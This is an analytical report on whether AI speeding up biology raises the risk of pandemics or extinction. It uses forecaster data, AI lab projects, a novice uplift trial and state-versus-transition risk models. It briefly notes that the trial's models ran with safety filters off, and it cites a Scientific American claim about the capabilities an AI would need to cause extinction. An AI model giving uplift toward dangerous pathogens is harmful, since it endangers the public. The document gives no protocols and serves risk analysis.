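# Whether Faster Biological Research Raises the Total Risk from Dangerous Biology

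## What does it mean to ask whether faster biology is more dangerous?

Biological research produces vaccines and treatments, but some of the same knowledge could lead people to cause disease, on purpose or by mistake. Dangerous biology means the knowledge, tools and living agents that could cause mass death through accident or attack. Artificial intelligence could let biologists make decades of discoveries in a few years, and people who study catastrophes disagree about how this would affect the risk. Some expect the total chance of a disaster to rise. Others think the same dangers would just arrive earlier, or that better defences would arrive with them. Much of the disagreement arises because "riskier" can refer to at least four different quantities.

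*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay that argues against hurrying AI as a protection from other dangers, compares risk at the same date and at the same level of biological progress. In its scenario, AI packs a hundred years of biological progress into the decade up to 2036. The essay ranks the risk in that 2036 above the risk in a 2036 where AI had stopped improving. It does not rank it against the risk in 2126, when biology without AI would have reached the same point at its old pace, because AI scientists might turn out safer than human ones per unit of research effort. Its minimum claim is that AI-accelerated science is more dangerous per unit of time.

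The essay's ranking assumes that nobody today could make a pathogen that kills everyone, because the necessary science does not exist, and that this science will probably exist within a hundred years. An AI model that refused every request for help with weapons would not change this, since general progress in biology brings the knowledge closer for everybody, including ill-intentioned scientists. The result for 2036 then follows almost by definition, because the world with AI has more knowledge at the same date. This does little to show whether speed itself is harmful, because the world without AI would still make the same discoveries over the following ninety years. The comparison with 2126 is more informative, but the essay's answer there is only "maybe not".

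Readers who replied to the essay disputed its premise. One guessed that states have had the ability to end the world for decades, at modest cost, but that none with the money has wanted to. The reader gave no real evidence for this, but if the guess is right, how many people can use the knowledge matters much more than whether it exists.

The essay's argument also has a gap. It sets aside the balance between attack and defence on the grounds that the ability to make such a pathogen goes from roughly zero to something above zero whatever the balance is. That establishes the direction of the change but not its size. One chance in a million per year and one chance in a hundred are both above zero, and defences strongly affect which of the two the world faces.

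### Four meanings of "riskier"

The hazard rate is the chance per year of a catastrophe at a given time, if none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period, and a cumulative risk of X gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−X). With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years, X is 0.1 and the probability is about 9.5%. The probability is slightly below 10% because the hazard in year 80 matters only if there was no catastrophe in the first 79 years. This difference is trivial when the cumulative risk is low but large when it is high. A hazard rate of 1% a year over the same century gives X = 1, but the probability of catastrophe is 63% rather than 100%.

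One unit of research here means the progress biology makes in one year at its pre-AI pace. The essay's century of progress is then 100 units, which take a hundred years without AI and ten years with it. Suppose, for illustration, that every unit carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe no matter when it is done, and that there is no other danger.

| Meaning of "riskier" | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
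| Hazard rate, per year | 0.1% | 1% |
| Risk per unit of research | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability of catastrophe by 2036 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Probability by the time biology has completed 100 units | 9.5% (in 2126) | 9.5% (in 2036) |

Someone who looks at the hazard rate will report that AI has made biology ten times as dangerous, while someone who looks at the probability of reaching the hundredth unit without a catastrophe will report that AI has changed only the timing. Both calculations are correct, and the two could argue for a long time without noticing that their beliefs about the world don't conflict.

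The equality in the bottom row assumes that all the danger comes from making discoveries (transition risk) and none from the years spent living with them (state risk). It also assumes that the risk per unit of research is constant, but speed could raise it. The essay argues that acceleration leaves less time to identify risks, for policy-makers to respond and to think about where to go. It presents these points as part of the case about risk per unit of time, but they are better read as reasons to expect a higher risk per unit of research. Suppose that regulators need two years to write a rule for a new technique. At the old pace, two units of research are completed before the rule arrives, and at ten times the pace, twenty are. One of the essay's readers objected that this assumes AI speeds up the research but not the management of it. If regulators also became ten times as fast, only two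 units would be completed before the rule arrived.

When total risk is compared by a fixed date, the choice of date can decide the answer. By 2036 the accelerated world in the table looks much worse. By 2126 the world without AI has a 9.5% probability of catastrophe, and the figure for the accelerated world depends entirely on what happens after 2036. If research continues at ten units a year with the same risk per unit, the accelerated world will have completed 1,000 units and its probability of catastrophe will be 63%. If the danger ends at the hundredth unit because defences have caught up, the probability stays at 9.5%. A claim that the accelerated world is riskier by 2126 therefore depends partly on a forecast of what people do in the ninety years after 2036.

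Extending the question to all future time makes this worse. If the hazard rate never falls, however low it is, catastrophe almost certainly happens eventually in both faster and slower worlds. A rate of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and 1% a year gives the same chance within a hundred. The total risk over all time differs between the two worlds only if the hazard rate eventually drops fast enough for its sum to stay finite. For that reason, many arguments about the long run assume a time of perils, a period of unusually high hazard after which the rate falls. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) applies the term to biology in particular. In its main scenario, scientific progress at some point causes a jump in the annual risk from man-made viruses, and the danger lasts until something ends it, such as a transformation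 of society by AI or ordinary progress in defences.

### The kinds of biological harm

"Biorisk" is often used broadly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) uses it to mean the risk that a biological event, such as the release of an agent, harms the health of people, animals or the environment, so the infection of a single laboratory worker would count. Mass death is a narrower category with several possible causes. A laboratory doing legitimate work could release an agent by accident, an individual or small group could carry out an attack, or a state could build biological weapons and then use them or lose control of them. Pandemics also arise naturally, and these are the only source of harm that research can reduce without first having added to it. Anyone who counts only the dangers that science creates will conclude that faster science is dangerous, because that count leaves out natural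 pandemics.

Clancy worries mostly about individuals and groups. He fears that advancing science will let terrorists, who now rely on bombings, shootings and hijackings, use deadlier engineered viruses. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. The deadliest in modern American history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This record is only somewhat reassuring. If the hazard rate for a mass-death attack had been 1% a year since 2001, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would still have been about 78%. The absence of such attacks is therefore evidence against very high rates but almost no evidence against moderate ones. It also comes from a period in which attackers had less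 knowledge to draw on.

Because there is so little history to draw on, the numbers in this field come largely from forecasters. Clancy relies on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated 59 questions about long-run dangers over several rounds. Half were superforecasters, generalists with a good record in short-term forecasting contests, and half were experts in those subjects. Two questions asked how likely it was that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, within a five-year period. For a genetically engineered pathogen, the median superforecaster gave 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The median expert gave 1.22%, 8% and 10.25% for the same dates.

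These forecasts give the cumulative chance of a pandemic by a given date, so they can only rise as the date gets later. To see whether the forecasters expected a time of perils, Clancy converted them into annual rates. The experts' figures put the chance of no such pandemic at 98.78% by the end of 2030 and 92% by the end of 2050, which implies a risk of 0.35% a year over those twenty years.

| Implied annual risk of a pandemic killing over 1% of humanity | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
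|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The experts' total risk for engineered pandemics keeps rising through the second half of the century, while their annual rate falls to a seventh of its peak. Whether their forecasts show biology as more dangerous in 2080 than in 2040 therefore depends on whether one uses the total or the annual rate. The rate falls partly because other events, such as an AI wiping out humanity, could happen before a pandemic does. Clancy tried to exclude these events, along with futures that AI transforms economically, and the experts' rate still fell, from 0.41% to 0.13%.

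Superforecasters put the risk from pathogens that nobody engineered at about the same level as the risk from engineered ones throughout, so on their view research that helped against all pandemics could remove roughly as much risk as engineering adds. The question's wording would also count a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory as not engineered, which blurs the comparison a little. Clancy himself calls the pattern weak evidence. Most of the changes over time are smaller than the spread of opinion among the forecasters, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. I would rely on the table for the rough size of the risks, between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a percent a year, but hardly at all for how they change over time.

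### Mass death and the end of civilisation

All these forecasts concern a pandemic that kills at least one person in a hundred. Such a disaster would be worse than almost anything in recorded history, but civilisation would very probably survive it. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* concerns a pathogen that kills everyone. The two risks need separate treatment because an argument that works for one can fail for the other.

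If civilisation recovers from a catastrophe, the harm is the lives lost, which we can weigh against the longer lives and higher incomes that a year of science brings. In Clancy's model, the benefits are greater as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to each person's chance of dying. The tournament's forecasts imply an addition of between 0.002% and 0.04%, so even the pessimists did not forecast enough deaths to outweigh the benefits of faster science by this measure.

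Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so how bad it would be depends on how much future one thinks there is to lose. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 0.023% a year during the time of perils, while the superforecasters' imply 0.00016%, about 140 times less. With the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of humanity's present welfare, which is not a demanding condition. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth 20,000 to 100,000 such years. The two groups also differ about twentyfold on ordinary mortality, but only their disagreement over extinction can change whether faster science does more good than harm.

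Both extinction figures rest mostly on judgement. In an October 2025 comment on *Ajeya's Quick takes*, an online discussion thread, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that there is not very much evidence for existential risk from biological causes. Killing everyone is also a different task from killing many people. A team writing in Scientific American named four capabilities an AI would need to cause human extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them. They still thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

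The hazard rates for extinction and mass death also start at different levels. If the essay is right that nobody can yet make an extinction-level pathogen, the hazard rate for extinction starts near zero, and in the short run better biology can only raise it. The hazard rate for mass death is already above zero, and natural pandemics account for a large share of it. Faster biology could raise or lower that rate.

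## How much has AI sped up biological research?

The worked example in the last section assumed that a century of biology could be packed into ten years. There is no evidence yet that AI has brought biology as a whole close to that pace. The existing evidence consists of a few individual projects, mostly reported by the companies whose models the projects used, and one large trial with beginners.

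The trial matters because AI can affect biology in two ways. It can help scientists make new discoveries, and it can help more people use what scientists already know. Only new discoveries count as acceleration, since learning an old technique doesn't produce new research. Wider access can still raise the risk. If biological research stopped tomorrow and AI then taught a million people to do what a thousand can do today, research would not have sped up, but the world would probably be more dangerous.

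### Help for beginners

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift in a working laboratory in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them had access to the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

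Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This comparison is weak evidence because, with only nine successes, the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and superforecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were far harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

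Partial progress is more informative because more participants made it. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is less trustworthy because they chose the analysis after the main one had failed to show a clear benefit, but it fits the step-by-step results. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped beginners a little.

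The help may have been small because the models often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect DNA sequences, and beginners may not know enough to recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

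The trial supports only limited conclusions about misuse. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which made the tasks easier than they would be for someone who had to obtain these first. But the models are now more than a year old, so the small effect found in 2025 is weak evidence that the effect is still small in 2026. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

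How much a model helps beginners is weak evidence of how much it speeds up research, because that depends mainly on how much it helps experts. A trained biologist can often tell when a model's answer is wrong and knows what to ask next, so a model that is of little use to a beginner could still save an expert weeks.

### New discoveries

The most thoroughly documented project aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid extracted from broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. The liquid needs many added ingredients, so the number of possible recipes is enormous. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments chosen by software. GPT-5 proposed a batch of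 recipes, a program checked that the robots could make them, and the robots mixed the ingredients and measured the protein. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes, or about 200 a day. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram that another team's best published recipe cost. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

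People did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol the robots followed, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the first round, repeated tests of the same recipe gave widely varying results, so the staff reformulated some of the stock solutions. They later bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but before that round the staff had improved both the DNA and the bacterial extract, and had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the other team's paper. Because all these changes were made at once, nobody can say how much of the jump came from the model.

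GPT-5 did contribute to the result. Before it had access to the other team's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients behind that team's savings, and only two of the 480 plates of experiments it designed had basic flaws. But Smith and colleagues compared their result with a published recipe. Measuring how much GPT-5 sped up the work would require a comparison with biologists, or an ordinary optimisation program, using the same robots for the same six months. Without that comparison, the 40% can only be credited to the robots, the staff and the model together. It may also be fairly specific to the test protein. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test showed visible amounts of only six.

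Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude, the company's AI model, designed proteins that stick to chosen targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs from the two best models worked, although the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Anthropic reported these results, but two outside laboratories did the testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Many of the targets are standard ones that protein designers have studied for years, so the results are easy to compare, but the problem is also easier than most new ones.

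Other researchers have used AI to design whole genomes. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and Li, 2026) reports using such models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Brian Hie, a computational biologist on the project, told Science News (*AI generated its first working genome*) that no AI had generated an entire genome before. The researchers chose a well-known natural bacteriophage as the template, set the criteria for a good design, and built and tested the nearly 300 most promising candidates, of which 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one.

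A success rate of about 5% is impressive for a whole genome, but people still had to build and test almost twenty designs for every one that worked. CAS, a scientific information service, argues that this burden will grow because the number of designs to build and screen rises much faster with genome length than the cost of computing does. If so, better models alone would not quickly make much larger genomes feasible. The project is also hard to express as a speed-up, since nobody knows how long biologists would have needed to produce these viruses without AI.

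### The disputed enzyme

There is an estimate of the time saved for the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

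Researchers normally search DNA databases with programs that sort genes by features chosen in advance, which miss unusual features that nobody anticipated. An expert reading the sequences can notice these but cannot read billions of sequences. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how they used Claude to do that reading. Their test case was reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates, and one copy noticed an unusual set of repeats beside one of the genes. An experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis, according to a company statement in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

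If we take the comparison at face value and read "weeks to months" as anything from two weeks to three months, the search was 16 to 100 times as fast as an expert. Most of that speed came from running 950 copies at once, which together worked almost 20,000 hours, roughly what one person works in ten years. The search was also only the first step. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports, and they still don't know what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved in the work, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and that they did not demonstrate gene editing.

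Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Claude may therefore have learned of the discovery from them. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude found the enzymes by examining the DNA directly, and they trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude saw the pattern in the data, but it doesn't settle whether earlier exposure made the model more likely to look there or to find the pattern interesting. The evidence also all comes from one party to the dispute.

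The speed-up from AI is how much earlier a discovery happens than it would have without AI, so the dates matter more here than who deserves credit. If Mestre is right, his group's publication would have revealed these enzymes anyway, so Claude may have brought the discovery forward by only a few months, even if it found them entirely independently. Scientists often make the same discovery separately, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Counting every AI discovery as progress that would not otherwise have happened will overstate the speed-up.

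### A century in a decade

Amodei also made the best-known prediction about how much AI could speed up biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would let biologists make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. He was describing AI far more capable than anything available at the time, so the modest results of existing projects don't refute his prediction, but they help show what would have to change for it to come true.

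A discovery takes as long as all its steps combined. Suppose AI makes the steps that take up a share s of the total time k times as fast. The whole process then becomes 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. This formula is Amdahl's law, from computer science.

| Share of the time that AI can shorten | Overall speed-up if AI makes that share 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
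| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The enzyme project shows how much slow steps limit the overall speed-up. Anthropic formed its research group in the spring of 2026 and announced the result in late September, so the work took about six months. If an expert's search would have added two months, AI made the whole project about 1.3 times as fast, even though it made the search dozens of times as fast. To reach Amodei's tenfold speed-up, AI would have to cut research time by at least 90%, which it cannot do without also speeding up the experiments.

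In its account of the Ginkgo project, OpenAI argues that automated laboratories will speed up biological research, because the bottleneck in much of life science is repeating the cycle of experiment and redesign. The project's timetable partly supports this claim. Each reaction normally ran for 20 hours, so six rounds would have taken about five days if the robots had run every plate in a round at the same time. They took six months. The last three rounds took only two of those months, though they used about as many plates as the first three. Most of the delay therefore came from something other than the time the reactions needed, and the team was already reducing it.

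Other experiments are slow because the biological processes they study take time. A study of ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to age, and a trial of a drug that prevents heart attacks has to wait until enough people in the comparison group have had one. Manufacturers then need time to build factories and show that each batch is safe. AI can shorten some of this indirectly by helping to find more effective drugs, though those drugs would still have to go through trials. Amodei argues that clinical trials take so long largely because most drugs work only slightly. Statistics support this, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large.

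These delays hold up treatments much more than knowledge. Researchers can learn how a virus works without a clinical trial, and the dangers this report covers come from knowledge. Measuring progress by approved medicines therefore shows a smaller speed-up than measuring it by discoveries, but the speed-up in discoveries matters more for the hazard rate. A later section discusses how the same delays could cause vaccines and other defences to fall behind the dangers.

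Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but the pace of a field depends on how many projects finish each year. A thousand AI scientists could run a thousand slow experiments in parallel, and the field would make more discoveries even if each experiment took as long as before. This works until laboratories run out of space, or until one discovery has to wait for another. The second limit would apply to dangerous capabilities that depend on a long chain of earlier results.

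None of the studies above measures the speed of biology as a whole, so any overall figure is a judgement. For 2026, a speed-up of between 1 and about 1.3 times seems reasonable. The projects in this section are showcases from well-funded teams, and even the enzyme search, where AI saved the most time, was only about 1.3 times faster overall. In narrow fields where design and analysis take up half the work, such as parts of protein engineering, the figure could already be close to 2. Speed-ups of five or ten times would require automated laboratories to become common and to handle far more kinds of experiment than mixing liquids on a plate. That could happen within a decade, but the only evidence so far is a forecast. In the last section's worked example, a speed-up of 1.3 times would raise the hazard rate only from 0.1% to 0.13% a year.

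## Does reaching the same discoveries sooner change the total risk?

Nobody knows how much AI will speed up biology, but we can work out how any given pace would change the total risk if biologists made the same discoveries in the same order. The answer depends on how much of the danger is state risk and how much is transition risk. A weapon that people already know how to build poses a state risk, because somebody might use it in any year, even if research has stopped. In their conference slides *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk.

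A reader of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* compared the problem to walking or running through rain. State risk is like falling rain, because someone who runs spends less time under it. Transition risk is like drops hanging motionless in the air, because a runner would hit as many of them as a walker.

The full paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), expresses this intuition mathematically. It models catastrophes that end civilisation, but the same calculations apply to any disaster that has some chance of happening each year. For pandemics that civilisation would survive, the calculations give the chance of at least one occurring. The results below assume that safety efforts stay fixed, and a later section considers how people would respond to the danger.

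### State risk

Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. If biology advances at dA/dt units a year, it spends 1/(dA/dt) years on each unit. At five units a year, for example, each unit takes a fifth of a year. The risk from one unit is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, and adding this up over every level gives the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) (dA/dt)^(−1) dA

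This equals the hazard rate integrated over time, ∫ δ dt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the variable from time to technology, which they can do because technology passes through each level exactly once. The pace of progress then appears in only one place, with a negative exponent, so moving faster through any range of levels reduces the risk from that range without changing the risk from the others. If the total is finite, acceleration must therefore lower it.

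This holds even when acceleration brings a more dangerous stage of research sooner. Suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year for the first 40 units of research, 1% for the next 20 and 0.1% for the last 40. At the normal pace of one unit a year, the annual risks add up to 0.28, which gives a 24% probability of catastrophe. At ten times the pace, they add up to 0.028, which gives a probability of 2.8%. In year five, however, the accelerated world is at the fiftieth unit and faces an annual risk of 1%, while the other world is at the fifth unit and faces 0.1%. People who compared the two worlds only on that year's risk would think acceleration had been a mistake.

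If the total hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, so acceleration cannot make it more likely. Acceleration can still bring it sooner by moving the world quickly to a higher hazard rate. Someone who cares about the people alive in the next few centuries would then have a good reason to prefer the slower pace.

A hazard rate that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly for survival to be possible. Suppose the rate is 1% a year divided by the level, so it is 0.5% at level 2 and 0.1% at level 10. At one level a year, the cumulative risk is 1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. Going ten times as fast divides this sum by ten, but it still grows without limit. If the level doubled every year, the cumulative risk would be 1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is only 2%. A permanent acceleration can therefore make survival possible where it was impossible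 before, though in this example the pace has to keep rising.

The distinction between finite and infinite total risk can also make the stakes look larger than they are. In the same example, at one level a year, the cumulative risk would reach only about 0.14 after a million years. Catastrophe is mathematically certain, but the world is fairly safe over any period that people plan for.

### Transition risk

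For dangers that come from research itself, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ. The exponent ζ (zeta) describes how strongly the hazard responds to the pace. Doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). In full, the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ̄ A^α (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

where δ̄ sets the general level of danger and α sets how much more dangerous later discoveries are than earlier ones. Acceleration lowers the total if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The value of α makes no difference to the direction. Even if the later discoveries are far more dangerous than the earlier ones, making all of them sooner changes the total only through ζ.

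Comparing two experiments that run side by side with the same two run one after the other shows what ζ means in practice.

| ζ | Total risk of two experiments side by side, compared with one after the other | Total transition risk at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half | One tenth |
| 0.5 | 0.7 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | Twice | Ten times |

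If the two experiments take place in separate laboratories that don't affect each other, each adds its own chance of disaster and ζ is 1. ζ would be below 1 for a laboratory where most of the danger comes from keeping it open, because a second experiment in the same month would add little. If ζ is 0, the hazard doesn't depend on the pace of research, which makes it a state risk. ζ would be above 1 if the experiments competed for the same safety staff, or if their discoveries became dangerous in combination before anyone had time to examine them.

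The example of the slow regulator from the first section gives a rough idea of how large ζ might be. Suppose biologists use a risky new technique throughout 100 units of research, and regulators need two years to write a rule that halves its risk. At the normal pace, biologists complete two units at full risk and 98 at half risk, which is equivalent to 51 units at full risk. At ten times the pace, they complete 20 at full risk and 80 at half risk, equivalent to 60. The total risk is 18% higher, so ζ is about 1.07. If the rule removed nine tenths of the risk, ζ would be about 1.4. It would reach 2 only if the rule removed all the risk, so ζ = 2 is a pessimistic assumption, at least for this kind of delay.

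### Roulette and the urn

The economist Charles Jones had already used the case of ζ = 1. In the draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010), he proposes a "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth, in which almost every new idea is beneficial but each has a tiny chance of killing a great many people. In this theory, the danger depends on how many new ideas society discovers, not on how quickly it discovers them.

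In Jones's simplest model, a person's chance of surviving to old age is e^(−δg), where g is economic growth over a generation and δ is a constant. People choose the growth rate that gives them the best life on average. If δ is 0.1 and extra consumption stays fairly valuable as people get richer, in one version of the model they choose to become five times as rich as their parents, with a one-in-three chance of early death. If extra consumption loses its value more quickly, they choose less and less growth, and eventually none. The risk can fall on each person separately or on everyone at once. Jones (2016), the published version, likewise concludes that the best rate of growth may be well below what is feasible.

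In the roulette model, the risk is therefore a reason for society to stop at some point, but not to go slowly before then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the same of Jones's later model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which considers when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. In one version, according to notes from Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If ζ is 1, an AI that delivered the same growth in four years would carry the same chance. If the danger came from each year of using AI instead, the chance would fall to about 4%. Whether a danger is a state risk or a transition risk can therefore matter far more than the exact annual figure.

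The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white, or beneficial, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft pointed out that faster growth only means drawing the balls sooner, so it doesn't change the total risk. That is right if the balls stay the same and come out in the same order. But a vaccine technology drawn early could make a later ball harmless, so an acceleration that changes the order can also change the risk. Trammell is now studying how the speed and order of new technologies affect catastrophic risk, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The analogy also fits state risk poorly, because a technology can exist for decades before anyone uses it to cause a disaster.

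Summaries can easily blur the difference between the two kinds of risk. The paper describes acceleration's effect on transition risk as ambiguous, with or without a policy response, but Goff (2025) describes the paper as showing that acceleration improves the odds of long-term survival in all cases, even with transition risk.

### A worked example

Most dangerous fields probably involve both state risk and transition risk. Suppose biology has 100 units of research ahead of it, with a state risk of 0.1% per year and a transition risk of 0.05% per unit.

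| | Normal pace | Ten times the pace, ζ = 1 | Ten times the pace, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years needed | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Total state risk | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total transition risk | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative risk | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 13.9% | 5.8% | 40% |
| Hazard rate, per year | 0.15% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Probability in the first ten years | 1.5% | 5.8% | 40% |

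With ζ = 1, acceleration more than halves the probability of catastrophe, even though it quadruples the hazard rate and makes the next ten years almost four times as dangerous. The entire reduction comes from spending 90 fewer years exposed to state risk. Acceleration can't remove the transition risk, so even reaching the hundredth unit instantly would carry a 4.9% chance of catastrophe.

With ζ = 2, the hazard from research is a hundred times as high for a tenth of the time, which adds more risk than the shorter period removes. The two paces carry equal total risk when ζ is about 1.45. The slow-regulator estimates above, 1.07 and 1.4, are both lower, so acceleration would still reduce the total risk in those cases.

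That conclusion depends on the mix of dangers. If we swap the two figures, so that state risk is 0.05% a year and transition risk is 0.1% a unit, the total at the normal pace is still 0.15, but the break-even value of ζ falls to about 1.16. A late rule that removes nine tenths of the risk would then be enough to make acceleration harmful. To tell whether acceleration raises or lowers the total risk, we therefore need to know the relative size of the two kinds of risk, not just that both exist.

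### What happens after the hundredth unit

The table covers only the period until the hundredth unit of research is complete, but the knowledge gained still poses a risk afterward. Suppose the accelerated world, with ζ = 1, finishes in ten years and does no more research for the next 90. If state risk stays at 0.1% a year, those 90 years add 0.09, and the cumulative risk over the century is 0.15, the same as at the normal pace. If completing the hundredth unit raises state risk to 0.3% a year, the 90 years add 0.27 instead. The cumulative risk is then 0.33, which means a 28% probability of catastrophe, about twice the probability at the normal pace.

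The slower world also moves to 0.3% a year in year 100, when it reaches the hundredth unit. The two worlds are identical from then on, so nothing later offsets the accelerated world's 90 extra years at the dangerous level.

This is consistent with the result that faster passage always lowers a finite total of state risk, because that result concerns an acceleration that puts the world permanently ahead of where it would have been. Here the slower world catches up, so the lead is temporary. In that case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect on state risk depends simply on whether the higher level of technology is more dangerous than the lower one.

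Suppose instead that research continues after the hundredth unit. State risk stays at 0.3% a year for another 100 units, until better defences end the danger, and each unit still carries a transition risk of 0.05%.

| Pace of research | Cumulative risk over 200 units | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Normal throughout | 0.50 | 39% |
| Ten times normal for the first 100 units, then normal | 0.41 | 34% |
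| Ten times normal throughout | 0.14 | 13% |

Speeding up research reduces the total risk a great deal if the speed-up lasts until the danger is over, but only a little if it ends just as the danger rises. It therefore matters whether AI speeds up biology lastingly or only for a while. The disputed enzyme discovery in the last section may have come only a few months early. If a dangerous discovery came that much sooner, it would add a few months of exposure without bringing safety any closer.

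The total risk also depends on whether the danger ends because of research. If safety arrives on a fixed date regardless of progress in biology, reaching the dangerous level sooner means spending more years there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example in which protection improves with calendar time while technology speeds up, and an avoidable catastrophe becomes certain.

### The safest pace

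In the worked example, when ζ was 2, the safest pace was faster than normal but far slower than ten times normal. At s times the normal pace, the cumulative risk over the 100 units is 0.1/s + 0.05 × s^(ζ−1). The first term falls as research speeds up, and the second rises if ζ is above 1.

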